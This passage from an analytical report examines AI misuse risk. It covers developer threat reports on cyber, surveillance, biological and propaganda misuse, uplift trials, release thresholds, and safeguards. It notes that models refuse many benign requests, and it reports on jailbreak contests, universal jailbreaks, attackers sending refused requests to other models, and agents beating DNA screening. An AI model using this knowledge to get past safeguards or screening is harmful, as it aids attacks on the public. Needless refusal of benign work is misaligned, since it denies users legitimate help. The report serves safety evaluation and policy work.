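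Claude also improved during the year. The score includes the model's contribution, so the same people making the same requests could have scored higher because Claude's answers were better. That would support the speed claim, but not the idea that more dangerous people had started using Claude.

The study's first key finding is that the number of people using AI for cyber operations is growing, but the reported shares don't establish this. If 521 of the accounts had come from the first half and 311 from the second, each half would have contained about 175 accounts of medium risk or higher, and the share would still have risen as reported.

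Anthropic could separate these explanations with data that only it holds. The most direct check is to run one fixed version of the detection software over stored records from both halves. If the share still rises, new detection software can't be the cause. Anthropic could also measure the delay between an account's first malicious request and its ban, which better detection should shorten. Reviewers could check whether Claude's improvement raised the scores by rescoring a sample of requests without seeing the answers or the dates.

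Estimating the number of attackers, including those nobody caught, takes a method that ecologists use to count fish. It needs two ways of finding accounts that don't depend on each other, such as the company's classifiers and tips from outside. Suppose the classifiers find 200 serious accounts in one half-year, tips lead to 40, and 20 of those 40 were already on the classifiers' list. The classifiers evidently catch about half of what exists, so the total is about

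200 × 40 / 20 = 400

In the next half-year, the classifiers find 300 serious accounts, tips again lead to 40, and 30 accounts are found both ways. The estimated total is 300 × 40 / 30, or 400 again. The classifiers would have caught 50% more serious accounts than in the previous half-year, from a population that hadn't changed. The estimate is too low if conspicuous accounts are more likely both to be flagged by classifiers and to be reported in tips, but it would be far more informative than a list of bans. Companies do receive such tips. Anthropic found one Russian propaganda operation after it was contacted by researchers at All Eyes on Wagner, a project that tracks the Russian mercenary group.

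Guru and colleagues report no such comparison. Anthropic has used their findings to adjust its classifiers towards the riskiest accounts, which should increase k. So a further rise in the share next year will be harder to interpret, unless Anthropic also publishes results from a detector it hasn't changed.

### What the September 2026 cases add

Readers can't infer a trend from Anthropic's September 2026 threat report, because its investigators picked unusual cases. The report does show how much a single group now attempts, almost always using models with weaker safeguards than the company's best models.

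The largest espionage case involved an operator whose methods and targets fit Russian state intelligence. The group targeted more than 20 organisations, mainly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe, including ministries, embassies, defence bodies and drone manufacturers. It copied the mailboxes of at least two makers of drone components and stole a complete software kit for a drone's vision system. It also took more than 300,000 national identity records from a government agency in North Africa. Microsoft's threat analysts had described one of the group's methods in July 2026, so that part of the account doesn't rely on Anthropic alone.

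Money motivated suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a collective that steals data and threatens to publish it unless the victim pays. They took over a terabyte of data from one technology provider, including millions of payment card records, and gained access to an airline's systems, which held tens of millions of passenger records. One affiliate broke into a software company and extracted data belonging to about 200 of its customers. Anthropic found that AI agents did nearly all the work in another theft, which affected more than 40 companies in about 34 hours.

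In one of the few cases where both attempts and successes are known, a French-speaking activist working alone attacked European political parties, media and think tanks, and got inside at least 14 of the 42 organisations on the target list. That success rate of about a third corresponds to p₁, the chance of success with the model's help. Nobody knows p₀, the same person's chance of success without Claude. Anthropic's view that such work used to take a whole team is expert opinion rather than a measurement of uplift.

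In the surveillance cases, the damage may come long after the work Claude helped with. An Iranian security organisation that claimed to have profiled 6,388 Iranians in one year used Claude to analyse 155,216 posts, in work that singled out 39 opposition accounts. Another operator, who was aligned with the Chinese government and spoke no Arabic, used Claude to write to people in Syria who might have access to Uyghur armed units, and offered them payment for information. Some of the people identified in such work may later face arrest or worse, but no incident database will link an arrest in Iran to a chatbot session months earlier.

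Anthropic's five biological cases concern research on chikungunya, bird flu, the virus family that includes smallpox, and venoms and toxins. In the bird flu case, the researcher exchanged thousands of messages with some of the company's weakest models over several weeks, and Anthropic judged the help mostly clerical, but in the smallpox-family case a newer model drafted an entire grant application in about an hour. The company also reviewed 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions and found roughly 35 separate research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. This review is a better guide to frequency than the five cases because it covers everything found in one population over one period. It suggests that worrying biological research is a small part of what these institutions use the model for, though the review did not cover their work on other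 models.

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reported that the company was increasingly finding attackers who combined several models. In one of Anthropic's biological cases, the developers of a research platform built it to send a competitor's model the requests that Claude would refuse. Two AI developers may therefore each report the same operation as a separate case, though neither has seen all of it. Adding up their reports would count some attacks twice and still miss part of the help the attackers received.

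Developers sometimes learn how an operation ended only because the user comes back. A weapons cell in Yemen test-fired a guided rocket and returned to Claude within hours to work out why it had apparently failed. Attackers' reports like this are useful, but those written to impress a superior or frighten a victim are less reliable than those written by engineers to solve a technical problem.

### Influence campaigns and their audiences

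Propaganda is easier to track after it leaves the developer's systems because it has to appear in public to work. Investigators rate its spread on the Breakout Scale, which runs from one (content confined to a single community on one platform) to six. Anthropic's September report applies the scale to campaigns of very different sizes.

| Who ran it | What it produced | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| A French advertising agency, apparently for paying clients | About 70 fake news sites and at least 8,913 articles | 2 |
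| An Istanbul technology company, aiming at Malaysian voters | About 1,000 fake accounts on X | 2 |
| One person in Bangladesh | At least 1,500 headlines and 300 false stories | 3 |
| Three Iranian state propaganda institutions | Plans, personas and posts, with paid promotion on over 100 channels | 3 |
| A Russian-linked operator in the Central African Republic | Daily material for a local radio station | 4 |

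How much these operations published had little to do with how many people they reached. The French agency published thousands of articles in about 20 languages and got almost no response from real readers, while the operator with a radio station had listeners from the start. Even a rating of three can mean very little reach. The Bangladeshi videos were rated three because they appeared on several platforms, but Anthropic found no evidence that they spread beyond the accounts that posted them.

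OpenAI's cases had long looked similar. Dark Reading's *OpenAI Disrupts 5 AI-Powered, State-Backed Influence Ops* (2024) says that none of the five campaigns the company reported on in May 2024 scored above two. Two campaigns of likely Chinese origin that OpenAI exposed in June 2026 scored one and two. The August case was a Russian operation built around a fake institute, and OpenAI found that the operation had reached "relatively small audiences". Brandt, a specialist in foreign influence at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, checked the institute's list of experts. At least three were her current or former colleagues, and none of those colleagues had heard of the institute.

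The two campaigns in OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published on 8 October 2026, went further, with ratings of four and five. Johnson (2026) notes in *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks to influence Western* that OpenAI had never before reported a campaign it considered high-impact.

*OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) describes a Russian campaign that ran a research centre in Latin America, whose local staff apparently didn't know whom they worked for. The campaign's main aim was to damage Ukraine's reputation in the region. Its operators used ChatGPT to fake leaked documents and script audio recordings, and some of the resulting claims spread widely enough to draw fact-checks and official denials. The Iranian campaign invented seven journalists and placed nearly 100 articles with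 about a dozen publications, one of which had almost two million Facebook followers. The same operators also generated batches of social media comments, which attracted few likes, views or replies.

The climb from two to five is weak evidence that AI has made propaganda more effective. Human employees wrote much of the Russian centre's research, and the Iranian articles reached readers through publications that already had an audience. OpenAI observed that both operations "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age", with AI making parts of the work easier. That would lower the cost of running campaigns, and perhaps lead to more of them, without making each one more persuasive.

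Some of the evidence of success also comes from the operators. NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) reports that they used ChatGPT to write progress reports for their superiors, and that one claimed to have provoked a response from a member of the European Parliament. Operators have reason to exaggerate to the people who pay them, so OpenAI was right to check the impact of the campaigns mentioned in these reports. It found that stories placed in established media seemed to reach more people than fake accounts did.

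Developers have interests too. One of the Chinese campaigns exposed in June had criticised data centre construction in the United States, and CyberScoop pointed out that OpenAI, which was raising money to build data centres, "is not a neutral party". OpenAI didn't claim that foreign propaganda was behind the opposition to them. Still, a company that chooses which investigations to publish can influence which threats people worry about, even if every case it publishes is accurate.

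Reach is also only a step towards harm. DiResta (2026), in *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, argues that AI can increase the quantity and quality of foreign influence campaigns, but that their effect on public opinion remains uncertain. In the experiments where AI-written propaganda changed people's minds, participants were given the text to read. To assess the harm from a planted article, an assessor would need to know how many people read it and how many of those believed it, and a publication's count of two million followers is a poor substitute for either number.

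## Measuring how much a model helps an attacker

Records of real misuse show what attackers did with a model, but almost never what they would have managed without it. To make that comparison, researchers run uplift trials, in which they give a model to one group of people, withhold it from a similar group, and set both the same task. The success rate with the model minus the rate without it is an estimate of u.

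### Designing an uplift trial

Trial designers have to decide which attackers the participants represent. Novices are the larger group, but *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, suggests that users with some university biology may benefit more because they can ask precise questions and judge the answers. Results from one group are therefore weak evidence about the other.

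The designer also has to choose a baseline for comparison. Most trials use the internet without AI, which shows what AI adds overall but not the marginal risk of releasing one more model. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses a small trial to inform its estimate of marginal risk. The trial compared the company's new model, Beam, with Kimi K3, a Chinese model that was already available.

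Researchers cannot ask volunteers to build a weapon, so they give them a substitute task, such as writing a plan or working in a laboratory with a harmless organism. Plans are much cheaper to test. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) describes how Anthropic gave groups of eight to ten people up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources, while others also had Claude with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. In July 2025 the institute listed no such trial at six other developers.

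Plans written with Claude Opus 4 scored 2.53 times as high as the internet group's, and those written with the smaller Sonnet 4 scored 1.70 times as high. These figures appear in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), which compares trials held since 2023 (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear). An earlier Anthropic trial, with 30 experts and Claude 3, found no significant uplift. These ratios don't measure u, because a plan can earn 60% of the marks and still fail every time because one step is missing, and no grader can tell how much a higher mark raises the chance of a working weapon.

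If a model refuses half the participants' questions, a poor result could mean that the model can't help much or that its refusals work. Removing the safeguards, as Anthropic did, lets a trial estimate u alone, and g can then be estimated in other tests.

### Benchmarks and expert red-teaming

Trials are slow, so developers rely heavily on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks that a model attempts on its own. Benchmarks are easy to repeat for each new model, and scores have been high for some time. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 beat 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, according to METR (2026), a research group that evaluates AI models.

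That score measures a dangerous capability, not uplift. Experts wrote the questions in precise technical language, whereas a novice has to work out what to ask, notice when an answer is wrong and carry out the steps by hand.

One design tests people on benchmark problems with and without a model's help. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave novices computer-based biology problems relevant to biosecurity. Those with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, and they outperformed experts on some of the tasks. This is strong evidence that models can bring beginners up to a professional's level on computer-based tasks, but the study did not test laboratory work.

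In red-teaming, specialists try to get dangerous help from a model and judge how useful it was. Anthropic red-teamed Claude Mythos 5.2 in 2026, with one scenario about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and another about rare earths. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the results in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. In the first scenario, 13 of 16 participants said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model, as did 14 of 16 in the second. Graders estimated that reproducing the work unaided would take 15 working days.

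Experts can find a danger that no benchmark includes. But an exercise like this has no control group. Nobody did the task without the model, so the 15 days is only an estimate. Anthropic has therefore used several methods together. For Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier model, it combined expert red-teaming with two uplift trials and a set of automated tests.

### The laboratory trial with 153 novices

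The best evidence on hands-on work comes from Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. Between June and August 2025 they brought 153 people into a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for 39 sessions of four hours each. Most were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks' practical experience of the main techniques. Everyone took a four-hour class in using language models. The researchers then randomly assigned 77 people to work with models and the internet, and 76 to work with the internet alone.

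The first group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. Neither group had a teacher. The researchers gave both groups goals but no protocols, and an inventory that mixed the right materials with irrelevant ones. Staff who judged the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

The five tasks were measuring tiny volumes of liquid, keeping human cells alive, assembling pieces of DNA, producing a harmless virus, and measuring RNA. Cell culture, DNA assembly and virus production together model the core of making a virus from its genetic sequence, and finishing all three was the main outcome.

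Four of the 77 people with models finished (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without (6.6%). A difference this small could easily be due to chance.

The secondary results mildly favour the models. In cell culture, 68.8% of the model group succeeded against 55.3% of the internet group, just short of statistical significance. Among people who attended at least 35 sessions, the gap was wider (79.7% against 62.5%) and significant. One significant result among several comparisons is weak evidence, but it is consistent with the other results. The model group also mastered cell culture about six days sooner, and more of its members reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing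 how few people had finished, so it deserves less confidence than the planned comparison.

Over the eight weeks, participants without a model grew more convinced that one would have helped them, while those with a model grew less convinced that it did. These changes in opinion should make anyone cautious about red-teaming results that depend on participants' guesses about how they would have done otherwise. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource.

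### What the trial could have missed

A trial in which nine people succeed can detect only a large effect. For two groups of n people each, with success rates p₀ and p₁, the usual approximation is

**n ≈ 7.84 × [p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁)] / (p₁ − p₀)²**

where 7.84 reflects two conventions, an 80% chance of detecting a real effect (the trial's power) and a 5% chance of a false alarm. Take a baseline of 5%, close to what the trial observed. To detect a rise to 20%, the formula requires

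7.84 × (0.0475 + 0.16) / 0.0225 ≈ 72

people per group, about the number Hong and colleagues had. To detect a rise from 5% to 10% it requires about 430. So a model could have doubled the novices' chance of success and the trial would probably have shown nothing. The researchers' own calculation agrees. They put the power at 36% if models doubled the odds of success, which would have meant a rise from 6.6% to about 12%, and at 73% if models tripled them.

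Fewer novices finished than expected. When designing the study, the researchers assumed that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the model group would finish, while outside experts and forecasters predicted 12% and 27%.

If models in mid-2025 had enabled a third of beginners to complete the core sequence, the trial would almost certainly have shown it. But the trial can't rule out a smaller effect, such as a u of five percentage points, which would still mean five more successes in every hundred attempts.

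The laboratory setting also made the work easier than a real attack in some ways and harder in others. The researchers supplied an equipped laboratory and the materials, both of which an attacker would have to get. They split the work into separate tasks and simplified some of them. But the rules prohibited participants from spending more than 156 hours on the work, practising at home or asking other people for advice, all of which a determined attacker could do.

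### Wrong advice, and newer models

In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) used the participants' conversations and notebooks to challenge many readers' view that the result proved a lack of practical skill stops novices whatever a model tells them. They focused on the DNA task, whose first step, choosing which pieces to join and by which method, needs no manual skill.

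In the original coding, 56 of the 60 people in the model group who requested materials had asked for the right ones, but many of the 56 ordered several pieces and then used the wrong ones. Judging by their last attempts, only 33 used the right pieces, and only 29 of those also used the right method. Twelve of the 29 made the correct product. That is 41%, about twice the 21% implied by the original count, so handling seems to have been less of an obstacle than the original coding suggested.

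This means that a good part of the failure was due to the models' advice rather than the novices' laboratory skills. How much is uncertain, because people who chose correctly may also have been better at laboratory work. On the generous assumption that better advice would have put all 60 on the right path and 41% of them would have succeeded, about 25 people would have completed the DNA task instead of 12. Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that mattered, and handle badly worded questions better. A repeat of the trial might therefore find more uplift, even if the novices were no more skilled.

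Newer trials haven't settled how much a model helps an attacker. Reflection asked novices to plan how to reconstruct a virus, using either Beam or Kimi K3, and scored the plans against 14 features that a working protocol would need. The trial was small, its result wasn't statistically significant, and nobody tested the plans in a laboratory. The company's laboratory trials were at an early stage in November 2026. The main evidence on how novices perform in the laboratory therefore still concerns models from mid-2025, which are several generations behind what an attacker can use now.

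### Tests of cyber and persuasion ability

Cyber evaluations need fewer stand-ins for a real attack, because the attack takes place on a computer and requires no laboratory work. An evaluator can build a practice network, have an AI agent attack it, and record whether the agent finds a weakness, gets in and reaches the data.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, reports that the model equalled or beat Claude Mythos 5.1 and Claude Opus 5 on every cyber evaluation in the card. Anthropic saw no sign that the model could develop novel offensive capabilities. These results compare models with each other. Estimating uplift also requires knowing how well an attacker does with ordinary hacking tools or last year's model, and how well they do against defenders who notice an intrusion and respond.

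The same document gives a reason not to treat ability and safeguards as independent. When Anthropic tested Opus 5.5 as an agent without the extra protections used in Anthropic's products, the model helped with legitimate and dual-use security work more often than any other model in the comparison, and it refused malicious requests least often. A single release can therefore raise u, and it can also raise g unless outer safeguards make up for it.

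Persuasion is easy to test in a randomized experiment by showing people a text and then asking for their opinions, but it is harder to choose what to compare the text with. In the propaganda experiment that Bengio and colleagues cite, AI-written text moved opinion by 21 percentage points, nearly as much as real covert propaganda. That is a large effect compared with no propaganda. But a state propaganda office can already produce slightly more persuasive text, so it would gain only speed and lower costs. Someone who can't write in the target language might gain nearly the full 21 points, if people read the text.

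A persuasive paragraph is only a small part of an influence campaign, so developers have begun to test the whole operation. In an Anthropic evaluation, a model plans and runs a simulated covert influence campaign. A version of Opus 5.5 with reduced safety training was more capable in this test than Opus 5 and slightly less capable than Mythos 5.1. The test is closer to what propagandists do, but a simulation doesn't measure whether real people would pay attention, and most known campaigns have failed to get that attention.

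### From results to threshold decisions

A developer has to turn this evidence into a yes-or-no decision. Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 concerns help with making existing weapons, where the typical worry is a novice with a known pathogen. CB-2 concerns help with creating novel weapons, where the question is whether a model can replace scarce experts.

In September 2026 Anthropic treated Opus 5.5 as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2. The company's main reasons were that Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1, which it had already placed below CB-2, and hadn't improved on several weaknesses that it had considered disqualifying in Mythos 5.1. Anthropic released Opus 5.5 with the same expanded biological safeguards as Claude Fable 5 and 5.1.

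A developer can treat a model as having reached CB-1 as a precaution, without anyone having measured how many novices could make a weapon with it. That decision is compatible with the weak result of the laboratory trial. If the developer waited for a significant result from a laboratory trial of novices, the evidence would be about models it had replaced a year earlier.

Two months later Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.2 was also below CB-2. No report from the expert teams had scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The model was very good at reviewing literature and analysing data, but it overestimated how novel small variations were and cited papers that were only superficially relevant. But the estimated time to reproduce the teams' work without the model had risen from 8.4 working days for Opus 5.5 to 15 for Mythos 5.2.

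Mowshowitz, who writes detailed commentaries on these documents, agreed with the verdict but objected to the method. He argued that developers gather a lot of data and then decide by feel, and he asked what higher number would have counted as crossing the threshold. At some point a model will bring a step change, or someone will get around the weaknesses that hold current models back, and he was "not convinced that this methodology will catch that day in advance".

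This objection is stronger for gradual gains and for gains discovered after release, which are harder to catch than a sudden jump. Anthropic tests before release, so a sudden jump in feasibility from 3 to 8 would presumably show up in time. But if a developer asks whether each model is much better than the last, it can answer no every time while the total change becomes enormous. The rise from 8.4 to 15 days was nearly a doubling in one step, and it didn't change the verdict. And if users discover after release how to make up for a model's poor judgement, for example by pairing it with a good scientist or a second model, what they can do with it will grow with no new model to test.

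A numerical threshold set in advance would help with gradual change, but the developer would have to leave it unchanged. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) records that the company updated its novel-weapons threshold in August. The company may have had good reasons, but readers comparing verdicts from before and after that date have to check whether they used the same threshold. Testing also gets harder as models improve, because a model may detect that it is being tested.

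### Whether knowledge is what attackers lack

Uplift trials mostly measure the value of information, and many biologists doubt that information is what stops attackers. An attack also needs materials, practical skill and an organisation that can keep people working together in secret. Suppose k is the chance that an attacker has correct instructions, and m the chance that everything else goes right. If a model only gives advice, it changes only k:

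**u = (k₁ − k₀) × m**

If m is 2%, even perfect instructions for people who previously had none would add at most two percentage points. Because of this bottleneck, uplift would stay within that limit however capable the model became.

Olvera argues in *Tacit Knowledge* that practical skill is the bottleneck. Delicate laboratory procedures depend on muscle memory and on recognising by sight or touch when something has gone wrong, and scientists learn this from mentors, not from texts. Because people rarely write it down, the training data of a model trained on the whole internet contains very little about it. Organisation is another obstacle. State weapons programmes with money and trained staff have often produced disappointing results, partly because living organisms behave unpredictably and partly because the know-how was spread over a team.

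Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, reply that this argument groups together skills of very different difficulty. A beginner can learn to pipette and keep samples sterile within weeks, even without a supervisor. Learning to run a whole protocol in order, or to recognise common failures, takes weeks to months. Only learning to diagnose undocumented failures takes years, and they argue that the simplest route to harm doesn't require it. They point to the 131,500 biology degrees that American institutions awarded in 2022, and to the 7,500 students who enter an annual competition in engineering living systems.

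Those students had teachers, equipment and legal supplies, so their numbers show that many people can learn the skills, but not that a lone attacker would. The trial by Hong and colleagues is better evidence. More than half the novices managed to grow cells with the internet alone, although this was thought to require a mentor. But hardly anyone completed the full sequence. Basic skill seems to be a lower barrier than the sceptics thought, but putting many steps together remains difficult.

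A more serious challenge to the bottleneck argument is that agents now do some of the work instead of only explaining it, which changes m as well as k. If better instructions raise k from 30% to 90% while m stays at 2%, the attacker's chance of success rises from 0.6% to 1.8%, so u is 1.2 percentage points. If an agent also doubles m to 4%, the chance rises to 3.6% and u is 3 points.

This has already happened in hacking, as Anthropic's September 2026 cases show. Biology is behind but moving in the same direction. In *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026), agents wrote the code that runs a laboratory robot. In three experiments with real samples, scripts by OpenAI's o4-mini-high, a 2025 model, made the robot assemble DNA with the expected sequence. The robot did the pipetting, so that step didn't require a person with trained, steady hands.

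Agents are also taking on some of the judgement that sceptics regard as human. OpenAI and the biosecurity start-up Red Queen Bio had GPT-5 improve a standard DNA procedure over several rounds of real experiments. The model proposed changes, analysed the results and tried again. Much routine lab work is messier. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, published in November 2026, introduces 100 tasks based on raw experimental data, because earlier benchmarks used tidy images chosen for scientific papers. GPT-6 Astra did better on these tasks than GPT-5.6 Sol, but OpenAI lists areas where models fall short.

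An attacker would still need a laboratory. A lab robot's owner has to allow the work, someone has to load the robot, and software can't produce controlled materials. As practical skill matters less, access to supplies may become the main bottleneck in biology. Suppliers of synthetic DNA control part of that access by screening orders for dangerous sequences. Liu and colleagues included a task that tests whether agents can get around such screening, and every agent they tested did better than the median expert.

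## Testing whether safeguards stop misuse

Uplift trials that remove a model's safeguards measure only u. An attacker faces the model as released, so the risk also depends on g, the share of attackers who get a capable model's help despite the safeguards.

GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, a survey that Isabella Duan, Zaheed Kara and colleagues published in August 2026, sorts current practice into five interventions. Developers can change the model itself by filtering the data before training and by training the model further afterwards. They can also control how people use it through monitoring and access control. The fifth intervention, evaluation before release, informs decisions about release and the design of the other safeguards. The survey covers cyberattacks and weapons of mass harm when the people misusing AI are outside government, so it is less useful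 for assessing fraud or misuse by states.

Developers combine these measures because they expect each one to fail sometimes, a strategy called defence in depth.

### Filtering the training data

The earliest safeguard is to remove documents on dangerous subjects from the data before training. It works best against harms that depend on specialised knowledge. According to Help Net Security's *Attackers keep finding new ways to fool AI*, filtering can reduce risks such as advice on weapons, but it doesn't get rid of simpler problems such as offensive text, because the datasets are too large to clean. It can't do much about fraud either, because a model that can write a payment reminder for a bank can also write a fake one.

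Filtering training data also makes a model less informed for honest users, such as vaccine researchers. A developer could switch off a classifier for one of these customers, but it can't restore the missing knowledge for that customer alone.

In October 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, published a direct test of training-data filtering in open-weight protein models, which are specialised tools for biology. AISI found the filtering effective and selective but "not necessarily durable against fine-tuning", meaning a short round of further training. Filtering is useful for open-weight models because users can't simply remove it as they could a separate classifier, but someone with the right data may be able to teach the model what was filtered out. A model connected to the internet may not need retraining if it can look the material up.

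### Training the model to refuse

After initial training, developers teach the model to refuse harmful requests by training it further on examples of good and bad answers. This refusal training can cover any subject, including fraud, and it stops people who ask directly and give up when refused.

A model's built-in safeguards hold up poorly against people who persist. In May 2026 the research organisation FAR.AI tested those of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, against requests about weapons, cyberattacks and terrorism. FAR.AI's *Security Stress Test* (2026) reports that attackers with little skill got past them 98 to 100% of the time. *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security* (Rescorla, 2026) explains why refusals are hard to make reliable. Training gives a model tendencies rather than the written rules that ordinary software follows, and even its designers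 can't reliably predict how it will respond to a new request. It may also answer the same request differently if asked twice.

Models also refuse harmless requests. Rescorla points out that this gives honest users a reason to reword the request and try again, sometimes pleading that their job depends on it. Attackers do the same, so needless refusals make it harder to tell the two apart.

### Classifiers on requests and answers

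Because classifiers run separately from the model, they can block an answer even when the model doesn't refuse the request, and developers can update them without retraining the model. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because testing couldn't rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help with biological weapons. Blocking a known jailbreak, as Anthropic's added classifier does in Fable 5, is weak evidence that a safeguard will stop jailbreaks nobody has found yet.

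In February 2026, AISI announced an automated technique for producing universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. These jailbreaks work across a range of harmful requests. Classifiers therefore raise the skill or effort an attacker needs, but they don't make a model safe against a well-equipped laboratory.

Because attacks are rare, even an accurate classifier can flag far more harmless queries than dangerous ones. Rescorla cites a report that OpenAI was serving over 2 billion queries a day in 2025. Suppose that one query in a million belongs to an attack, and that a classifier catches 99% of those while wrongly flagging one harmless query in a thousand. Each day it would catch 1,980 of the 2,000 dangerous queries and flag about 2 million harmless ones. Only about one flag in a thousand would be correct. A developer can't ban people on that basis, so it needs either a slower second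 check or a mild response to a flag, such as passing the query to a weaker model, as Anthropic does with Fable.

The biosecurity organisation SecureBio measures both kinds of error with 542 biology prompts written by experts. Its *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) follows models from ten developers between 6 October and 5 November. Most scores stayed flat, but the share of benign prompts that one Anthropic model answered rose from about 37% to 57% in early November, which still left about 43% unanswered. Either the model or a classifier can cause such refusals, and the effect on the user is the same.

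### Monitoring and bans

Someone who spreads a project over many innocent-looking requests may get each one past a classifier. Monitoring an account's behaviour over days or weeks is meant to catch this. The evidence that monitoring works comes mainly from developers, as with the September cases in ABC7 San Francisco's *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI* (2026). Yet the bird flu researcher had already used Claude for several weeks, and the lone activist had got into at least 14 organisations.

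Rescorla uses covert distillation to show how hard misuse can be to find. One Chinese laboratory made more than 3 million exchanges with Claude to copy it, and even that is a very small fraction of a large service's traffic. Somebody planning a single attack might need only a few hundred exchanges, although their content would be more suspicious.

Bans matter mostly because they limit retries. Suppose each attempt to get dangerous help succeeds 3% of the time. Without bans, a patient attacker will almost certainly succeed in the end. If each failed attempt also carries a 10% chance of a ban, the chance of succeeding before losing the account is

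0.03 / (0.03 + 0.97 × 0.10) ≈ 24%

This reduces honest users' privacy, since the developer has to keep and inspect conversations that may include medical or financial details. Some honest users will also lose their accounts by mistake.

### Identity checks and restricted access

In the last example, an attacker who can open three accounts has a 55% chance, and one who can open ten has a 93% chance. Identity checks make new accounts harder to get, so much of a ban's value depends on them. In December 2026, Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* called for wider use of "Know Your Customer" measures, banks' term for checking who their clients are, with stricter checks where the risk is higher.

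Restricted access limits who can use a capability. SecureBio divides its prompts by who should be able to get answers. It thinks developers should restrict the narrow set of highest-risk topics, open potentially risky research to verified scientists, and let everyone ask about ordinary biology. OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 in the summer of 2026, and the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76* quotes the company as working with the government on "a repeatable process for future model releases".

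This safeguard slows vetted users somewhat, but it shuts out people who can't pass the vetting, such as students, amateurs and scientists at little-known institutions. It can also fail if attackers can make the restricted tool themselves, so in October 2026 AISI tested whether AI coding agents could re-create published biological tools from limited information.

### How testers attack safeguards

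The simplest test is to send a model harmful requests and count refusals, but a model that refused everything would get a perfect score. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (1 December 2026) introduces an index that also gives credit for answering harmless requests. The index includes a test of whether refusals hold under common adversarial techniques.

Outside red teams come closer to imitating a real attacker, and some developers give them versions of a model that are never released to the public. SecureBio received access to OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October 2026, three weeks before its release. It tested versions with full safeguards, a version with the biological classifiers switched off, and one with no biological safeguards. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes a serious weakness in the version with the classifiers switched off, which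 rarely refused requests for help with evading biological screening. SecureBio gave OpenAI its preliminary findings on 30 October. An updated version that SecureBio received a week later refused every such request.

The versions with full safeguards had refused throughout, so a tester with access only to the finished product would have seen a perfect score without learning that the classifiers provided all the protection. The case is good evidence for defence in depth, since the classifiers blocked what the model itself did not refuse. It also shows that a developer can weaken a layer from one model to the next without noticing, because SecureBio had found more refusals in earlier OpenAI models tested the same way.

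System cards, the documents developers publish about a new model, sometimes report the layers separately too. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5.5 reports a low refusal rate in tests without the company's extra protections, which means the model depends heavily on those protections.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models before and after release. Developers use its findings to strengthen their safeguards, according to the UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet*. AISI's first public summary, the *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, concluded that safeguards were improving but still vulnerable to jailbreaks. UKTN's *AI safeguards ‘improving’ but still ‘vulnerable’, report finds* (2025) says that AISI could get around the safeguards of every system it tested, and that protection varied between companies.

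Bounty programmes and public contests bring in far more people. The security company Gray Swan has paid over $1 million in prizes since 2024. Its newest contest ran from 16 to 27 November 2026, and Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* lists 4,508 participants, who made 5.7 million attempts to break the models and succeeded in 2.8% of them. Only 1,179 people, about a quarter, broke any model, and they averaged 133 successful attempts each. The success rate was 0.3% against the hardest model to break, GPT-6.1 Terra, and 11.4% against the easiest, Nemotron 3.5 Super VL.

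Gray Swan also runs a fixed set of attacks on each new model. The last column below, calculated from Gray Swan's biological figures, gives the number of attempts an attacker would need for a 50% chance of at least one success, assuming attempts are independent and nobody bans the account.

| Model, November 2026 | Chemical safeguards broken, per attempt | Biological safeguards broken, per attempt | Attempts for an even chance |
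|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% | 24 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% | 21 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% | 11 |

Attackers who can keep trying can therefore succeed easily even when each attempt has a low chance of success. The second key update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) reported that sophisticated attackers succeeded about half the time when they had ten attempts, which corresponds to nearly 7% per attempt on the same assumptions.

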